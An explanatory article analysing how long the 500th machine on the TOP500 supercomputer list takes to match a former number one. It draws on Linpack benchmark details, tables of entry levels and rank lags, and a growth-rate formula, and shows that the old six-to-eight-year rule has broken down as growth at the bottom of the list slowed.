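# The lag between the top and the bottom of the TOP500 supercomputer list

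## The TOP500 list and the six-to-eight-year rule

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners or makers have reported a test result. Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier started it at the University of Mannheim in 1993, and a new edition has come out every June and November since. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflop/s, or about two billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The last machine on the list reaches 2.857 petaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so the leader is about 770 times as fast.

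The list's compilers used to say, as a rule of thumb, that a speed good enough for first place would be only just good enough for 500th six to eight years later. The rule matters for AI because training the most capable models takes computers that few organisations own, and a dependable lag would allow a rough estimate of when many others could own equally fast ones. But the rule has failed. Japan's K computer led the June 2011 list with a speed that R&D World gives as 8.16 petaflop/s, and more than fifteen years later the machine in 500th place has about a third of that speed.

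### A fixed number of places

From 1986 to 1992 Meuer opened a yearly seminar in Mannheim with a count of the world's supercomputers. Counting was easy at first because everyone agreed that a supercomputer was a vector computer, a machine that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Only a handful of firms built them, Cray Research above all. The agreement broke down around 1990, when smaller vector computers came on sale along with massively parallel machines, in which many simpler processors share the work. Meuer's last count, in 1992, came to 530 machines. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) recall in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that nobody could learn much about the market from a count of such unequal machines.

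The TOP500 defines a supercomputer by its rank. A minimum speed would have become outdated within a few years. Strohmaier and Meuer (2003) explain in *Supercomputing* that they needed a definition that did not depend on a machine's design and that changed as computers got faster. A fixed rank meets both requirements. The number 500 has no deep meaning; earlier studies had led the compilers to expect to find at least that many suitable machines.

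The entry level, the speed a machine needs to get onto the list, is the speed of the machine in 500th place. In June 1993 it was 0.4 gigaflop/s. In June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), it was 2.66 petaflop/s, and by November it had risen by 7%. The entry level depends on how fast chips are, how many organisations buy large machines, how long they keep them and whether they report them.

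Reporting is voluntary, and some large centres do not take part. Owners and manufacturers send in their own results, and the compilers check what they can, but TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* admits that "errors are bound to exist". According to R&D World's *Call for Participation in the 46th TOP500 List* (2015), that edition excluded any machine whose main purpose was a high place in the ranking.

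### The Linpack test

A ranking needs one number per machine, and the TOP500 takes it from a benchmark, a standard test program. This one is Linpack, or HPL in the version for large parallel machines. The task is to solve a dense system of linear equations: given a table of coefficients A with n rows and n columns, and a list of n numbers b, find the x for which Ax = b. Meuer and Gietl, in *Supercomputers*, the written version of a lecture that Meuer gave at the House of Lords in London in April 2012, spell out the conditions. The machine must use a standard form of elimination (LU factorisation with partial pivoting), and the compilers take the number of operations from a formula instead of counting them:

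operations = (2/3)n^3 + O(n^2)

The second term is negligible when n is large. Dividing the operations by the running time gives the speed.

For n = 10 million, the formula gives about 6.7 × 10^20 operations. At its measured speed, LineShine would need five minutes for them, and the machine in 500th place would need about 65 hours, if it had enough memory for the 800-terabyte table. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that each operator may choose the problem size and tune the software to get the best result. This freedom is why a single test could work for both the leader of 1993 and a leader some 37 million times as fast. The best speed a machine reaches is its Rmax, which determines its rank. Rmax is always lower than the theoretical peak; LineShine reaches about 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

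Because the operation count comes from a formula, the list's compilers have to forbid some shortcuts. A method that needed fewer operations would finish sooner, and the machine would be credited with work it never did. The rules therefore ban Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, as well as solving the system at low precision and then refining the answer. Strohmaier and his co-editors accept that the ranking doesn't reflect better algorithms, which in many fields cut the computing needed for a given result.

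The TOP500 uses the Linpack benchmark mostly because results for it already existed. Sieslack, in *Jack Dongarra on TOP500*, quotes its inventor, University of Tennessee computer scientist Jack Dongarra, calling the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". In 1979, Dongarra published timings for 23 computers in an appendix to a software manual so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. By the early 1990s he had collected figures for almost every machine of interest. A rival set of tests, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, was closer to real scientific work, but its published results covered no more than 40% of the systems.

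Linpack is often criticized for overstating how fast machines run real programs, because it mainly measures arithmetic and barely tests memory, which limits the speed of many programs. Strohmaier and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing each year's number one with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific applications on large machines. Between 1993 and 2014 the winning applications ran on average at about half the leader's Linpack speed, and the two series grew at nearly the same rate, by factors of 1.85 and 1.89 a year. Because the exaggeration stayed roughly constant, it probably matters little when measuring how speeds change over time. This evidence covers only the top of the list, though, since the prize-winners ran mostly on machines in the first three places, and Dongarra himself expected the gap between Linpack and real applications to widen.

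### Speed, precision and total computation

Supercomputer speed is measured in flop/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) per second. The prefixes are giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). Meuer and Gietl date the first gigaflop/s machine to 1986 (the Cray-2), the first teraflop/s machine to 1997 (Intel's ASCI Red) and the first petaflop/s machine to 2008 (IBM's Roadrunner).

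A machine's place on the TOP500 is a decent guide to its worth for simulation but a poor one to its worth for AI, partly because the two need different numerical precision. Linpack requires FP64, in which each number takes up 64 bits and carries about sixteen decimal digits. Simulations of weather or nuclear weapons need that precision because small rounding errors pile up over millions of steps. Training an AI model does not, and AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, at which many chips run several times faster. The speedup varies by chip, so lower precision can change the order of the machines. On HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that allows lower precision, LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its ordinary score. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer ending El Capitan's reign* reports that El Capitan, the American machine in second place on the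 TOP500, reaches 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its ordinary score, which puts it ahead of LineShine.

Speed is also different from an amount of computation, which is measured in FLOP, without the "per second". The training compute of an AI model is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A machine running at one exaflop/s performs 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. The machine in 500th place in November 2026 could perform the same number in about 350 days at its Linpack speed. A slow machine can therefore match a fast one's total by running for longer, so a lag in speed does not translate directly into a lag in what somebody could train.

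### Where the six to eight years come from

The rule came from a chart on which the compilers plotted the speeds of the first and 500th machines on each list. They used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and extended the lines to predict future speeds. In 1997, ASCI Red was the only machine on the list above one teraflop/s, and Meuer announced that by 2005 the list would contain nothing slower. HPCwire quotes him as saying that many of his listeners probably thought he was crazy. His prediction had come true by June 2005, eight years after only the first-place machine was that fast, which is consistent with the rule.

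In *The TOP500 Project*, a set of slides for a Microsoft event in Frankfurt in October 2008, Meuer (2008) labeled two periods on the projection "6-8 years" and "8-10 years". The slide doesn't explain the labels. People usually take the first to mean the time from first place to 500th, and the second to mean the time from 500th place to a notebook computer. Meuer and Gietl confirm that reading in their 2012 London paper, where they write that a system usually takes six to eight years to drop from first place to 500th, and that it takes another eight to ten years before a notebook is as fast.

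The rule is based on a fit to 39 lists, in which the speed of the first machine doubled every 13.2 months and that of the 500th every 13 months. Because these rates are nearly equal, the lag between the two stays nearly constant in years. The rule is an observed regularity with no underlying law, and it holds as long as the two growth rates stay nearly equal.

The evidence was also older than it looked, because a lag of six to eight years takes that long to observe. In June 2012 the entry level was 60.8 teraflop/s. That was above the Earth Simulator, the Japanese leader of 2002 (35.86 teraflop/s), but still below the first version of IBM's BlueGene/L, which took first place in November 2004 (70.72 teraflop/s). So when Meuer and Gietl stated the rule, no leader that had arrived after 2002 had yet fallen below the entry level. For those later leaders the rule was a forecast, and a bold one,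 since Meuer and Gietl expected the list to contain only petaflop/s machines from 2016 on.

The notebook prediction looks even less reliable. Meuer and Gietl expected a notebook to reach one teraflop/s in 2015, eighteen years after ASCI Red. They reported that a powerful notebook reached 70 gigaflop/s at the start of 2012, six times the speed of four years earlier. At that pace, notebooks would not have reached one teraflop/s until about the end of 2017.

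### Levels, budgets and leaders

The six-to-eight-year claim in the London paper is better read as being about a level of speed, although its wording describes a machine that starts at the top of the list and sinks to the bottom. Machines leave the list for all sorts of reasons, and some of them grow. IBM's BlueGene/L led the November 2004 list as a beta version, at 70.72 teraflop/s. The full machine, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, grew in stages and led the list at 280.6 teraflop/s in November 2005 and at 478.2 in November 2007. Each of these speeds should be counted separately. The rank lag is the time from a number one's debut at a given Rmax to the first list whose entry level equals or exceeds that Rmax, even if the machine has been scrapped by then.

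A fixed rank does not correspond to a fixed budget either. The price of the 500th machine is not tied to what an ordinary university or a mid-sized company can afford. If many organisations decide to spend more, the performance needed to make the list rises even when chips get no better. If they keep their old machines, or if new hardware goes to buyers who do not report, it can stall while chips improve quickly. Something like this is happening now. TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems on the November list, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organisation's explanation that AI data centres are buying up the components and that technical progress has not slowed.

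The price lag is a separate measure, defined as the time until a former leader's speed can be bought for some stated small sum. Meuer and Gietl give the example of the Cray-2, which cost roughly 22 million dollars in 1986. In 2011 Apple sold a tablet with two-thirds of its performance for 500 dollars. They describe this as a price drop by a factor of 44,000, but the drop per unit of speed is nearer 29,000, before adjusting for inflation. A speed can become cheap without becoming common among the top 500, or common without becoming cheap, so there is no reason to expect the price lag to match the lag within the list.

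Both lags concern what could be called absolute exclusivity, which is how long a leader is alone, or nearly alone, in having a particular speed. Relative exclusivity is the distance between the current leader and everyone else, and it can stay just as large after a former leader's absolute exclusivity has run out. Meuer and Gietl estimated that speeds rise a thousandfold every eleven years, which is a factor of about 43 in six years and 150 in eight. If the six-to-eight-year rule had held perfectly, then when the 500th machine matched a former number one, the current number one would have been about 43 to 150 times as fast as either of them.

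## How long the 500th machine took to match each former leader

IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, took first place in June 2008 at 1.026 petaflop/s. The machine in 500th place ran at 9.0 teraflop/s, according to TOP500, so Roadrunner was 114 times as fast. Under the six-to-eight-year rule, the 500th-place speed should have matched Roadrunner's between June 2014 and June 2016.

The entry level did not pass Roadrunner's June 2008 speed until November 2019, a rank lag of 11.4 years. It was 432 teraflop/s in June 2017, well under half of Roadrunner's speed, and 548 teraflop/s that November, according to CDRinfo's *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest Supercomputer List* (2017). In June 2019, TOP500 (2019) announced that all 500 machines had reached a petaflop/s, three years later than Meuer and Gietl had expected. The slowest ran at 1.022 petaflop/s, still 0.4% slower than Roadrunner.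 In November 2019, TOP500 (2019) put the entry level at 1.142 petaflop/s.

The 500th machine took seven or eight years to match the speed of the leaders up to 2001 and fifteen years to match Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that led in November 2010. The 500th machine has not yet matched any later leader.

### Counting from list to list

Each rank lag has to use the Rmax from the list on which the count starts, because operators change and remeasure their machines. Roadrunner had reached 1.105 petaflop/s by June 2009, but its speed fell to 1.04 after Los Alamos divided the machine up differently, as TOP500 noted that November. The choice doesn't change Roadrunner's end date, since all three of its listed speeds lie between the entry levels of June and November 2019. The choice matters more for recent machines. El Capitan took the lead at 1.742 exaflop/s, and its operator has since remeasured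 it at 1.809, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Pairing the new speed with the old date would start the count before El Capitan had recorded that speed.

The measured lags are imprecise because the list comes out only in June and November, at alternating intervals of five and seven months. A new leader that enters the list in June may have been running at full speed since the winter, which makes the measured lag too short. The 500th machine may pass the old leader's speed just after a list comes out, which makes the measured lag too long. Each error can reach about half a year. A difference between lags of 7.0 and 7.6 years therefore means very little, but the timing of the lists can't explain a difference between 8 and 15 years.

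Retired machines are another source of error. The compilers remove a machine from the list once its owner has shut it down, but they depend on the owner to tell them. In 2019 they learned only after publishing the June list that the Japanese research institute RIKEN had shut down a machine called Shoubu system B in March, and they then removed it. Removing a machine lets a slower one in at the bottom, so unreported retirements make the published entry level slightly too high and the lags slightly too short.

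### The entry level since 1993

The lags depend on the entry-level series, which draws on several sources. Dongarra's slides, *HPC* (2021), give the first entry level as 422 megaflop/s. TOP500's summaries give the values for 2008, 2009 and most later years, including TOP500 (2020) for both lists of that year. The values for June 2024 and November 2025 come from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), which compares countries' machines with the size of their economies. The table also includes the speed in 100th place where a later test uses it.

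| List | 500th place | 100th place |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.422 Gflop/s | |
| November 2007 | 5.9 Tflop/s | 12.97 Tflop/s |
| June 2008 | 9.0 Tflop/s | 18.8 Tflop/s |
| November 2008 | 12.64 Tflop/s | |
| June 2009 | 17.1 Tflop/s | 39.58 Tflop/s |
| November 2009 | 20 Tflop/s | 47.72 Tflop/s |
| June 2012 | 60.8 Tflop/s | |
| June 2017 | 432 Tflop/s | |
| November 2017 | 548 Tflop/s | |
| June 2019 | 1.022 Pflop/s | |
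| November 2019 | 1.142 Pflop/s | 2.57 Pflop/s |
| June 2020 | 1.23 Pflop/s | |
| November 2020 | 1.32 Pflop/s | |
| June 2021 | 1.52 Pflop/s | |
| June 2024 | 2.13 Pflop/s | |
| June 2025 | 2.44 Pflop/s | 16.59 Pflop/s |
| November 2025 | 2.57 Pflop/s | |
| June 2026 | 2.662 Pflop/s | 21.85 Pflop/s |
| November 2026 | 2.857 Pflop/s | 22.74 Pflop/s |

(TOP500's summary for November 2019 prints the 100th-place figure with the wrong unit, which would make that machine thousands of times faster than the leader.)

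The entry level rises much more slowly than it once did. It more than doubled in the seventeen months from June 2008 to November 2009, but didn't quite double in the more than five years from June 2021 to November 2026.

### The lags

Most of the leaders' speeds come from TOP500's gallery of number ones. R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015) lists the same speeds for the machines up to Tianhe-2, but much of its text matches the gallery word for word, so it is hardly an independent check. The speed of Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that first led in 2016, comes from TOP500's *June 2018* (2018).

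Some leaders' speeds fall between two widely spaced values in the entry-level series. For these, the end date is an interpolation that assumes steady exponential growth between the two values. If the entry level rises from a to b in T months, it reaches a speed R after

t = T × ln(R/a) / ln(b/a)

months. For the CM-5, the American leader of the first list, a is 0.422 gigaflop/s in June 1993 and b is 5.9 teraflop/s in November 2007, 173 months later. The CM-5's 59.7 gigaflop/s is 141 times the first entry level, and the formula gives about 90 months, or December 2000. The next list came out in June 2001, eight years after the CM-5's debut. An asterisk marks each date found in this way. Most of these dates could be wrong by one list, and the CM-5's perhaps by two, because it rests on a single growth rate for fourteen years.

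| Number one | Debut at this speed | Rmax | First list with an entry level at least as high | Rank lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 59.7 Gflop/s | June 2001* | 8.0 |
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.068 Tflop/s | June 2005* | 8.0 |
| ASCI White, first version | November 2000 | 4.9 Tflop/s | November 2007* | 7.0 |
| ASCI White, improved | June 2001 | 7.2 Tflop/s | June 2008 | 7.0 |
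| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 35.86 Tflop/s | June 2011* | 9.0 |
| BlueGene/L, beta | November 2004 | 70.72 Tflop/s | November 2012* | 8.0 |
| BlueGene/L, enlarged | November 2005 | 280.6 Tflop/s | June 2016* | 10.6 |
| BlueGene/L, final | November 2007 | 478.2 Tflop/s | November 2017 | 10.0 |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 Pflop/s | November 2019 | 11.4 |
| Jaguar | November 2009 | 1.759 Pflop/s | November 2022 or June 2023* | 13.0 or 13.6 |
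| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.57 Pflop/s | November 2025 | 15.0 |
| K computer | June 2011 | 8.16 Pflop/s | none yet | over 15.4 |
| Sequoia | June 2012 | 16.32 Pflop/s | none yet | over 14.4 |
| Titan | November 2012 | 17.59 Pflop/s | none yet | over 14.0 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.86 Pflop/s | none yet | over 13.4 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93.01 Pflop/s | none yet | over 10.4 |
| Summit | June 2018 | 122.3 Pflop/s | none yet | over 8.4 |
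| Fugaku | June 2020 | 416 Pflop/s | none yet | over 6.4 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1.102 Eflop/s | none yet | over 4.4 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1.742 Eflop/s | none yet | over 2.0 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.198 Eflop/s | none yet | over 0.4 |

The rule was fairly accurate at first. The 500th machine took seven or eight years to match the CM-5, ASCI Red and both versions of ASCI White, at the upper end of what the compilers claimed. The same calculation gives between seven and about eight and a half years for the four machines that led between the CM-5 and ASCI Red: the Numerical Wind Tunnel, Intel's Paragon, Hitachi's SR2201 and the CP-PACS. The date for ASCI Red also has outside support, since the whole list had passed one teraflop/s by June 2005, as Meuer had predicted.

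The Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as ASCI White, a jump that TOP500 calls unparalleled in the history of the list. The 500th machine needed extra time to cover that jump, which explains the nine years more simply than an early start to the decline would. The time fell back to eight years for the first BlueGene/L, which was only twice as fast as the Earth Simulator.

After that the lag lengthened quickly. Every new top speed from November 2005 on has a lag of at least ten years, except those set less than ten years ago. The first BlueGene/L and Tianhe-1A debuted six years apart, but the 500th machine reached their speeds thirteen years apart.

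Tianhe-1A's speed and the entry level of November 2025 both round to 2.57 petaflop/s, which counts as a match. If the 500th machine was slightly slower than Tianhe-1A, the match came in June 2026 and the lag is 15.6 years.

### Leaders still waiting

The K computer's rank lag is already more than 15.4 years, and its final length is not yet known. The entry level would have to grow 2.9-fold to reach the K computer's speed, and it grew 2.5-fold in the seven years since November 2019. Unless growth speeds up, the lag will exceed twenty years.

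Statisticians call such cases censored because the data end before the wait does, so the lag is known only to exceed some value. Averaging only the finished lags would badly underestimate the typical lag, because more recent leaders are included only if their lags were shorter. A leader from June 2011 could be among the finished cases only if its lag were 15.4 years or less, and a leader from June 2018 only if its lag were 8.4 years or less. The eleven finished lags in the table average a little under ten years. Adding just the K computer, Sequoia, Titan and Tianhe-2, as if the entry level had matched all four today, raises the average to eleven years. The true average for those fifteen must be higher, because the entry level has not yet matched any of the four.

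The 500th machine has still not matched six former leaders, from the K computer to Summit, after more than eight years, so each is already an exception to the rule. The four later leaders are too recent to test it. Fugaku will reach the eight-year mark first, in June 2028. To match it by then, the entry level would have to rise 146-fold in a year and a half.

### The same test at 100th place

Because 500th place is the last on the list, a change in who reports small machines would affect the speed there more than at any other rank. The speed in 100th place is therefore a useful check on conclusions drawn from 500th place.

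| Number one | Lag to 500th place (years) | Lag to 100th place (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | 9.0* | 7.0* |
| Roadrunner | 11.4 | 9.0 or less |
| Tianhe-1A | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| K computer | over 15.4 | about 12 or 13* |
| Sequoia | over 14.4 | about 13.0 |
| Titan | over 14.0 | 13.0 or 13.6 |
| Tianhe-2 | over 13.4 | over 13.4 |

The figure for Roadrunner is an upper limit because CDRinfo counted 138 machines above a petaflop/s by June 2017, which almost certainly put 100th place above Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflop/s. The K computer's figure is the roughest because it is interpolated between November 2019 and June 2025, which would allow anything from nine to fourteen years. Sequoia's is firmer. In June 2025, 100th place was only 2% faster than Sequoia, according to TOP500, so it had probably just passed it.

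The lag to 100th place has also grown, from about seven years for the leader of 2002 to about thirteen for those of 2012. Using 500th place exaggerates the trend but does not create it. From 2007 to 2019, the 100th machine was consistently a little more than twice as fast as the 500th. By June 2025 it was nearly seven times as fast, and in November 2026 it was eight times as fast. The effect is clearest for Tianhe-1A. The 100th machine caught up with it in November 2019, when the 500th caught up with Roadrunner, but the 500th took six more years to catch up with Tianhe-1A.

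A few dozen organisations therefore have much faster machines than the entry level suggests. But 50th place has been slower to catch up with TaihuLight than it was with the Earth Simulator. In June 2008, six years after the Earth Simulator's debut, the machine in 50th place ran at 35.2 teraflop/s, within 2% of the Earth Simulator's speed. In November 2026, more than ten years after TaihuLight's debut, the machine in 50th place runs at 55.81 petaflop/s according to Tom's Hardware, or 60% of TaihuLight's speed. Only 27 machines on that list reach 100 petaflop/s.

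### The standings in 2026

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led three lists in a row from November 2024. LineShine, a new entry, displaced it in June 2026 with a speed 22% higher. No machine in China had led since TaihuLight in 2017 (TOP500, 2026). LineShine is unusual among the fastest machines because it has no accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors) that do nearly all the arithmetic in El Capitan. It draws 42.2 megawatts, compared with El Capitan's 29.7. LineShine also leads on a second benchmark, HPCG, scoring 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4, according to TOP500. HPCG solves sparse systems of equations, in which most coefficients are zero, and is closer than the ranking benchmark to the memory-heavy work of real simulations.

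The top ten did not change between June and November. The last column compares each machine with the entry level of November 2026.

| Rank | Machine | Location | Rmax (Pflop/s) | Times the entry level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2,198 | 770 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | 633 |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1,353 | 474 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1,012 | 354 |
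| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1,000 | 350 |
| 6 | HPC7 (Eni) | Italy | 571.5 | 200 |
| 7 | Eagle (Microsoft) | United States | 561.2 | 196 |
| 8 | HPC6 (Eni) | Italy | 477.9 | 167 |
| 9 | Fugaku | Japan | 442.0 | 155 |
| 10 | Alps | Switzerland | 434.9 | 152 |

In June 1993 the leader was 141 times as fast as the 500th machine. Today even the tenth-place machine has a bigger lead over the 500th. The fastest newcomer in November, South Korea's Hanggang, ranked 12th at 342.6 petaflop/s. In his summer 2026 talk *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, Dongarra identifies the 500th machine of June as a Lenovo system with Intel processors and 78,336 cores, compared with 13.8 million cores in LineShine.

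### What became of the leaders

El Capitan, Frontier and Fugaku are the only former number ones still in the top ten. Few former leaders stay on the list long enough to fall close to 500th place, because their owners usually shut them down while they are still fast.

Los Alamos switched off Roadrunner in March 2013, less than five years after its debut. Its speed was still more than ten times the entry level, and the 500th machine took another six and a half years to match it. In November 2017, Titan was in fifth place and the K computer in tenth. In August 2019, RIKEN shut down the K computer, at about ten times the entry level, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut down Titan, at about seventeen times. Oak Ridge retired Summit in November 2024, at more than sixty times the entry level.

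Owners upgraded other leaders so heavily that the original configurations no longer existed. Oak Ridge rebuilt Jaguar into Titan in 2012. The owners of Tianhe-2 replaced its five-year-old accelerators with Chinese ones, raising its speed from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflop/s by June 2018.

The cost of electricity is probably one reason operators retire machines that are still among the fastest. Fugaku and Alps have almost the same Linpack speed, but Fugaku draws 29.9 megawatts, about four times as much as Alps, which draws 7.1.

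A flagship's working life is much shorter than its rank lag. Roadrunner ran for less than five years and had a lag of 11.4 years. The K computer ran for about eight years and has a lag of more than 15.4 years. By the time the 500th machine catches up, the owner has scrapped the flagship and often bought a much faster machine.

### From 500th place to a notebook

The second half of the compilers' rule predicts that a notebook will match the 500th machine's speed another eight to ten years later. This is easy to test because Dongarra has marked his own laptop on his charts of the TOP500. The laptop ran at 166 gigaflop/s in 2021 and 426 gigaflop/s in 2026.

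The interpolated entry level reached 166 gigaflop/s in the middle of 2002, so Dongarra's 2021 laptop was about nineteen years behind. It reached 426 gigaflop/s around the end of 2003, so his 2026 laptop is more than twenty-two years behind. The powerful 70-gigaflop/s notebook that Meuer and Gietl described at the start of 2012 was between ten and eleven years behind the 500th machine. Their rule was only slightly off when they stated it, but the lag has roughly doubled since then.

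Laptops have been gaining on the list in relative speed. The 500th machine was about 9,200 times as fast as Dongarra's laptop in 2021 and about 6,200 times as fast in 2026. The lag in years still grew because it depends on how fast the list was growing two decades ago. In the early 2000s the entry level doubled about once a year, so when Dongarra's laptops became 2.6 times as fast over five years, they advanced less than a year and a half through the list's history.

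If both halves of the rule held, a laptop would match the speed of a number one machine after 14 to 18 years. But 29 years after ASCI Red led the list in June 1997, Dongarra's laptop has 40% of its speed.

To satisfy the rule in 2026, a notebook would have to match the 500th machine of 2016, which ran at close to 300 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. That is about 700 times the speed of Dongarra's laptop. Faster laptops may well exist, but the gap is too large to be explained by his choice of laptop.

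## How growth rates set the lag, and why it lengthened

Rank lags have doubled since the 1990s mainly because the entry level grows more slowly than it used to. The formula that gave the interpolated dates also shows the effect of growth on the lag. Let R be a leader's Rmax at its debut, E the entry level on the same list, and g the factor by which the entry level grows each year. After t years the entry level is E × g^t. It reaches R when t equals

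lag = ln(R/E) / ln(g)

On the compilers' logarithmic chart, the lag is the horizontal distance between the leader's line and the 500th machine's. The vertical gap between them is ln(R/E), where R is the leader's performance and E is the 500th machine's. The lower line rises by ln(g) a year, where g is its annual growth factor, so it takes ln(R/E)/ln(g) years to reach the leader's current level.

Growth at the top after a leader's debut does not affect that leader's lag. The 500th machine needs the same time to reach Roadrunner's speed whether the next number one is twice as fast or a hundred times as fast. A new flagship pushes one machine off the bottom of the list, as any newcomer does, so an exaflop/s machine raises the entry level no more than a 30-petaflop/s machine would. Growth at the top does affect the next leader's lag, because it determines how far ahead of the 500th machine that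 leader starts.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the leader's speed, so doubling that speed adds only the time the entry level takes to double. That time was about 13 months before 2008 and is now more than five years.

### Three worked cases

In June 1993 the CM-5 was 141 times as fast as the 500th machine. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the entry level grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. The formula divides the natural logarithm of 141 by that of 1.91, which gives 4.95/0.647, or 7.7 years. The measured lag was 8.0 years. This agreement is only weak evidence for the formula, because the measured lag depends on a date interpolated by also assuming steady growth.

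Roadrunner is a better test, because the published lists show when the entry level passed it. It debuted at 114 times the entry level, and Strohmaier and colleagues put growth after 2008 at a factor of 1.55 a year. Dividing the natural logs of these numbers (4.74/0.438) gives a lag of 10.8 years, and the actual lag was 11.4. They published the growth rate in 2015, so anyone could have used it to predict the date four years ahead, to within about half a year. At the old rate, the lag would have been 7.3 years. Roadrunner's lead was smaller than the CM-5's, so its longer lag comes entirely from slower growth.

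The slowdown also lengthened the lags of machines that had debuted before it. The enlarged BlueGene/L reached 280.6 teraflop/s in November 2005. By June 2008, 2.6 years later, it was still 31 times as fast as the 500th machine. If the 500th machine's speed grows by a factor of 1.55 a year, closing that gap takes another 7.9 years. The total lag is then about 10.4 years, close to the measured 10.6. At the old growth rate, it would have been 7.9 years.

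In November 2026, LineShine is 769 times as fast as the 500th machine. The entry level rose from 1.32 petaflop/s in November 2020 to 2.857 now, growing by a factor of 1.137 a year. The formula therefore gives a lag of 6.65/0.129, or about 52 years. This figure reflects how slowly the bottom of the list is moving at present and would be a poor forecast. If growth returned to a factor of 1.55 a year, the lag would fall to 15 years.

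The table applies each of the three growth rates to the gaps of five leaders. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) gives the entry level of 716 teraflop/s used for Summit's gap.

| Leader and list | Speed relative to the entry level | Lag at 1.91 a year | Lag at 1.55 a year | Lag at 1.137 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, June 1993 | 141 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 38 |
| Roadrunner, June 2008 | 114 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 37 |
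| Summit, June 2018 | 171 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 40 |
| Fugaku, June 2020 | 338 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 45 |
| LineShine, November 2026 | 769 | 10.3 | 15.2 | 52 |

Slower growth at the bottom of the list explains most of the increase in the lag. With the 1993 gap and the growth rate of the 2020s, the lag would be 38 years. The gap has also widened more than fivefold since 1993, which would have added less than three years to the lag at the old growth rate but adds another 13 years at the 2020s rate.

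The same algebra shows when the lag stays constant from one leader to the next. If the speeds of successive leaders grow by a factor h a year, a leader that debuts one year later has a lag that is longer by

ln(h)/ln(g) − 1

years. When the six-to-eight-year rule worked, h and g were almost equal, so the result was close to zero. From Fugaku's debut to LineShine's, the leader's speed grew by 1.32 a year and the entry level by 1.137. At those rates, each year's delay in a leader's debut adds about 1.2 years to its lag.

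### Two slowdowns

The growth rate of 1.55 that worked for Roadrunner does not work for Tianhe-1A. At that rate, the entry level would have risen from 20 teraflop/s in November 2009 to Tianhe-1A's speed at the end of 2020. The 500th machine reached that speed five years later, because growth had slowed a second time after Strohmaier and colleagues published their analysis.

| Period | Yearly growth of the entry level | Time to double |
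|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 1.94 | 12.5 months |
| June 2008 to June 2009 | 1.90 | 13 months |
| June 2009 to June 2019 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| June 2019 to June 2021 | 1.22 | 3.5 years |
| June 2021 to June 2026 | 1.12 | 6.2 years |

(These rates use only the first and last value of each period. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted curves to all the lists, which is why their figures differ slightly.)

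Strohmaier's charts date the first break to June 2008. The entry levels suggest that it came about a year later, since they rose by 90% between June 2008 and June 2009. The second break was larger and came around the middle of 2019. HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) reports Strohmaier as saying that performance gains for supercomputers in general had been slowing since 2017, and that nobody should expect a ten-exaflop/s machine by 2030. Recent growth supports that forecast. The top speed only doubled between Frontier's debut in 2022 and LineShine's in 2026, and at that pace the leader of November 2030 would run at less than five exaflop/s.

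If the entry level had kept growing by a factor of 1.91 a year after June 2008, the 500th machine would now run at about 1.35 exaflop/s, which is Frontier's speed. With a factor of 1.55, it would run at about 29 petaflop/s, ten times its actual speed. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) makes a similar comparison using TOP500's own chart, and concludes that the trend implied a threshold of more than 10 petaflop/s for the November 2025 list. That figure must refer to the slower trend after 2008, since the earlier trend would have required about 700 petaflop/s.

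Another yardstick is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Supercomputer researchers often turn it into a doubling of speed every 18 months, or a factor of 1.59 a year. In *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020) examined all 10,708 machines that had appeared on the list up to 2018. They projected the CM-5's speed forward at the Moore's law rate and found that every number one since 1997 had been faster than the projection. On average, a new number one was twice as fast as the one it replaced.

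Over 33 years, the entry level has barely outpaced Moore's law. In June 2008 it was 21 times as high as an 18-month doubling from the first list would have made it. It was still 15 times as high in June 2019, but only 1.3 times as high in November 2026. LineShine, by contrast, is still seven times as fast as the same doubling from the CM-5 would predict.

### The number of processors

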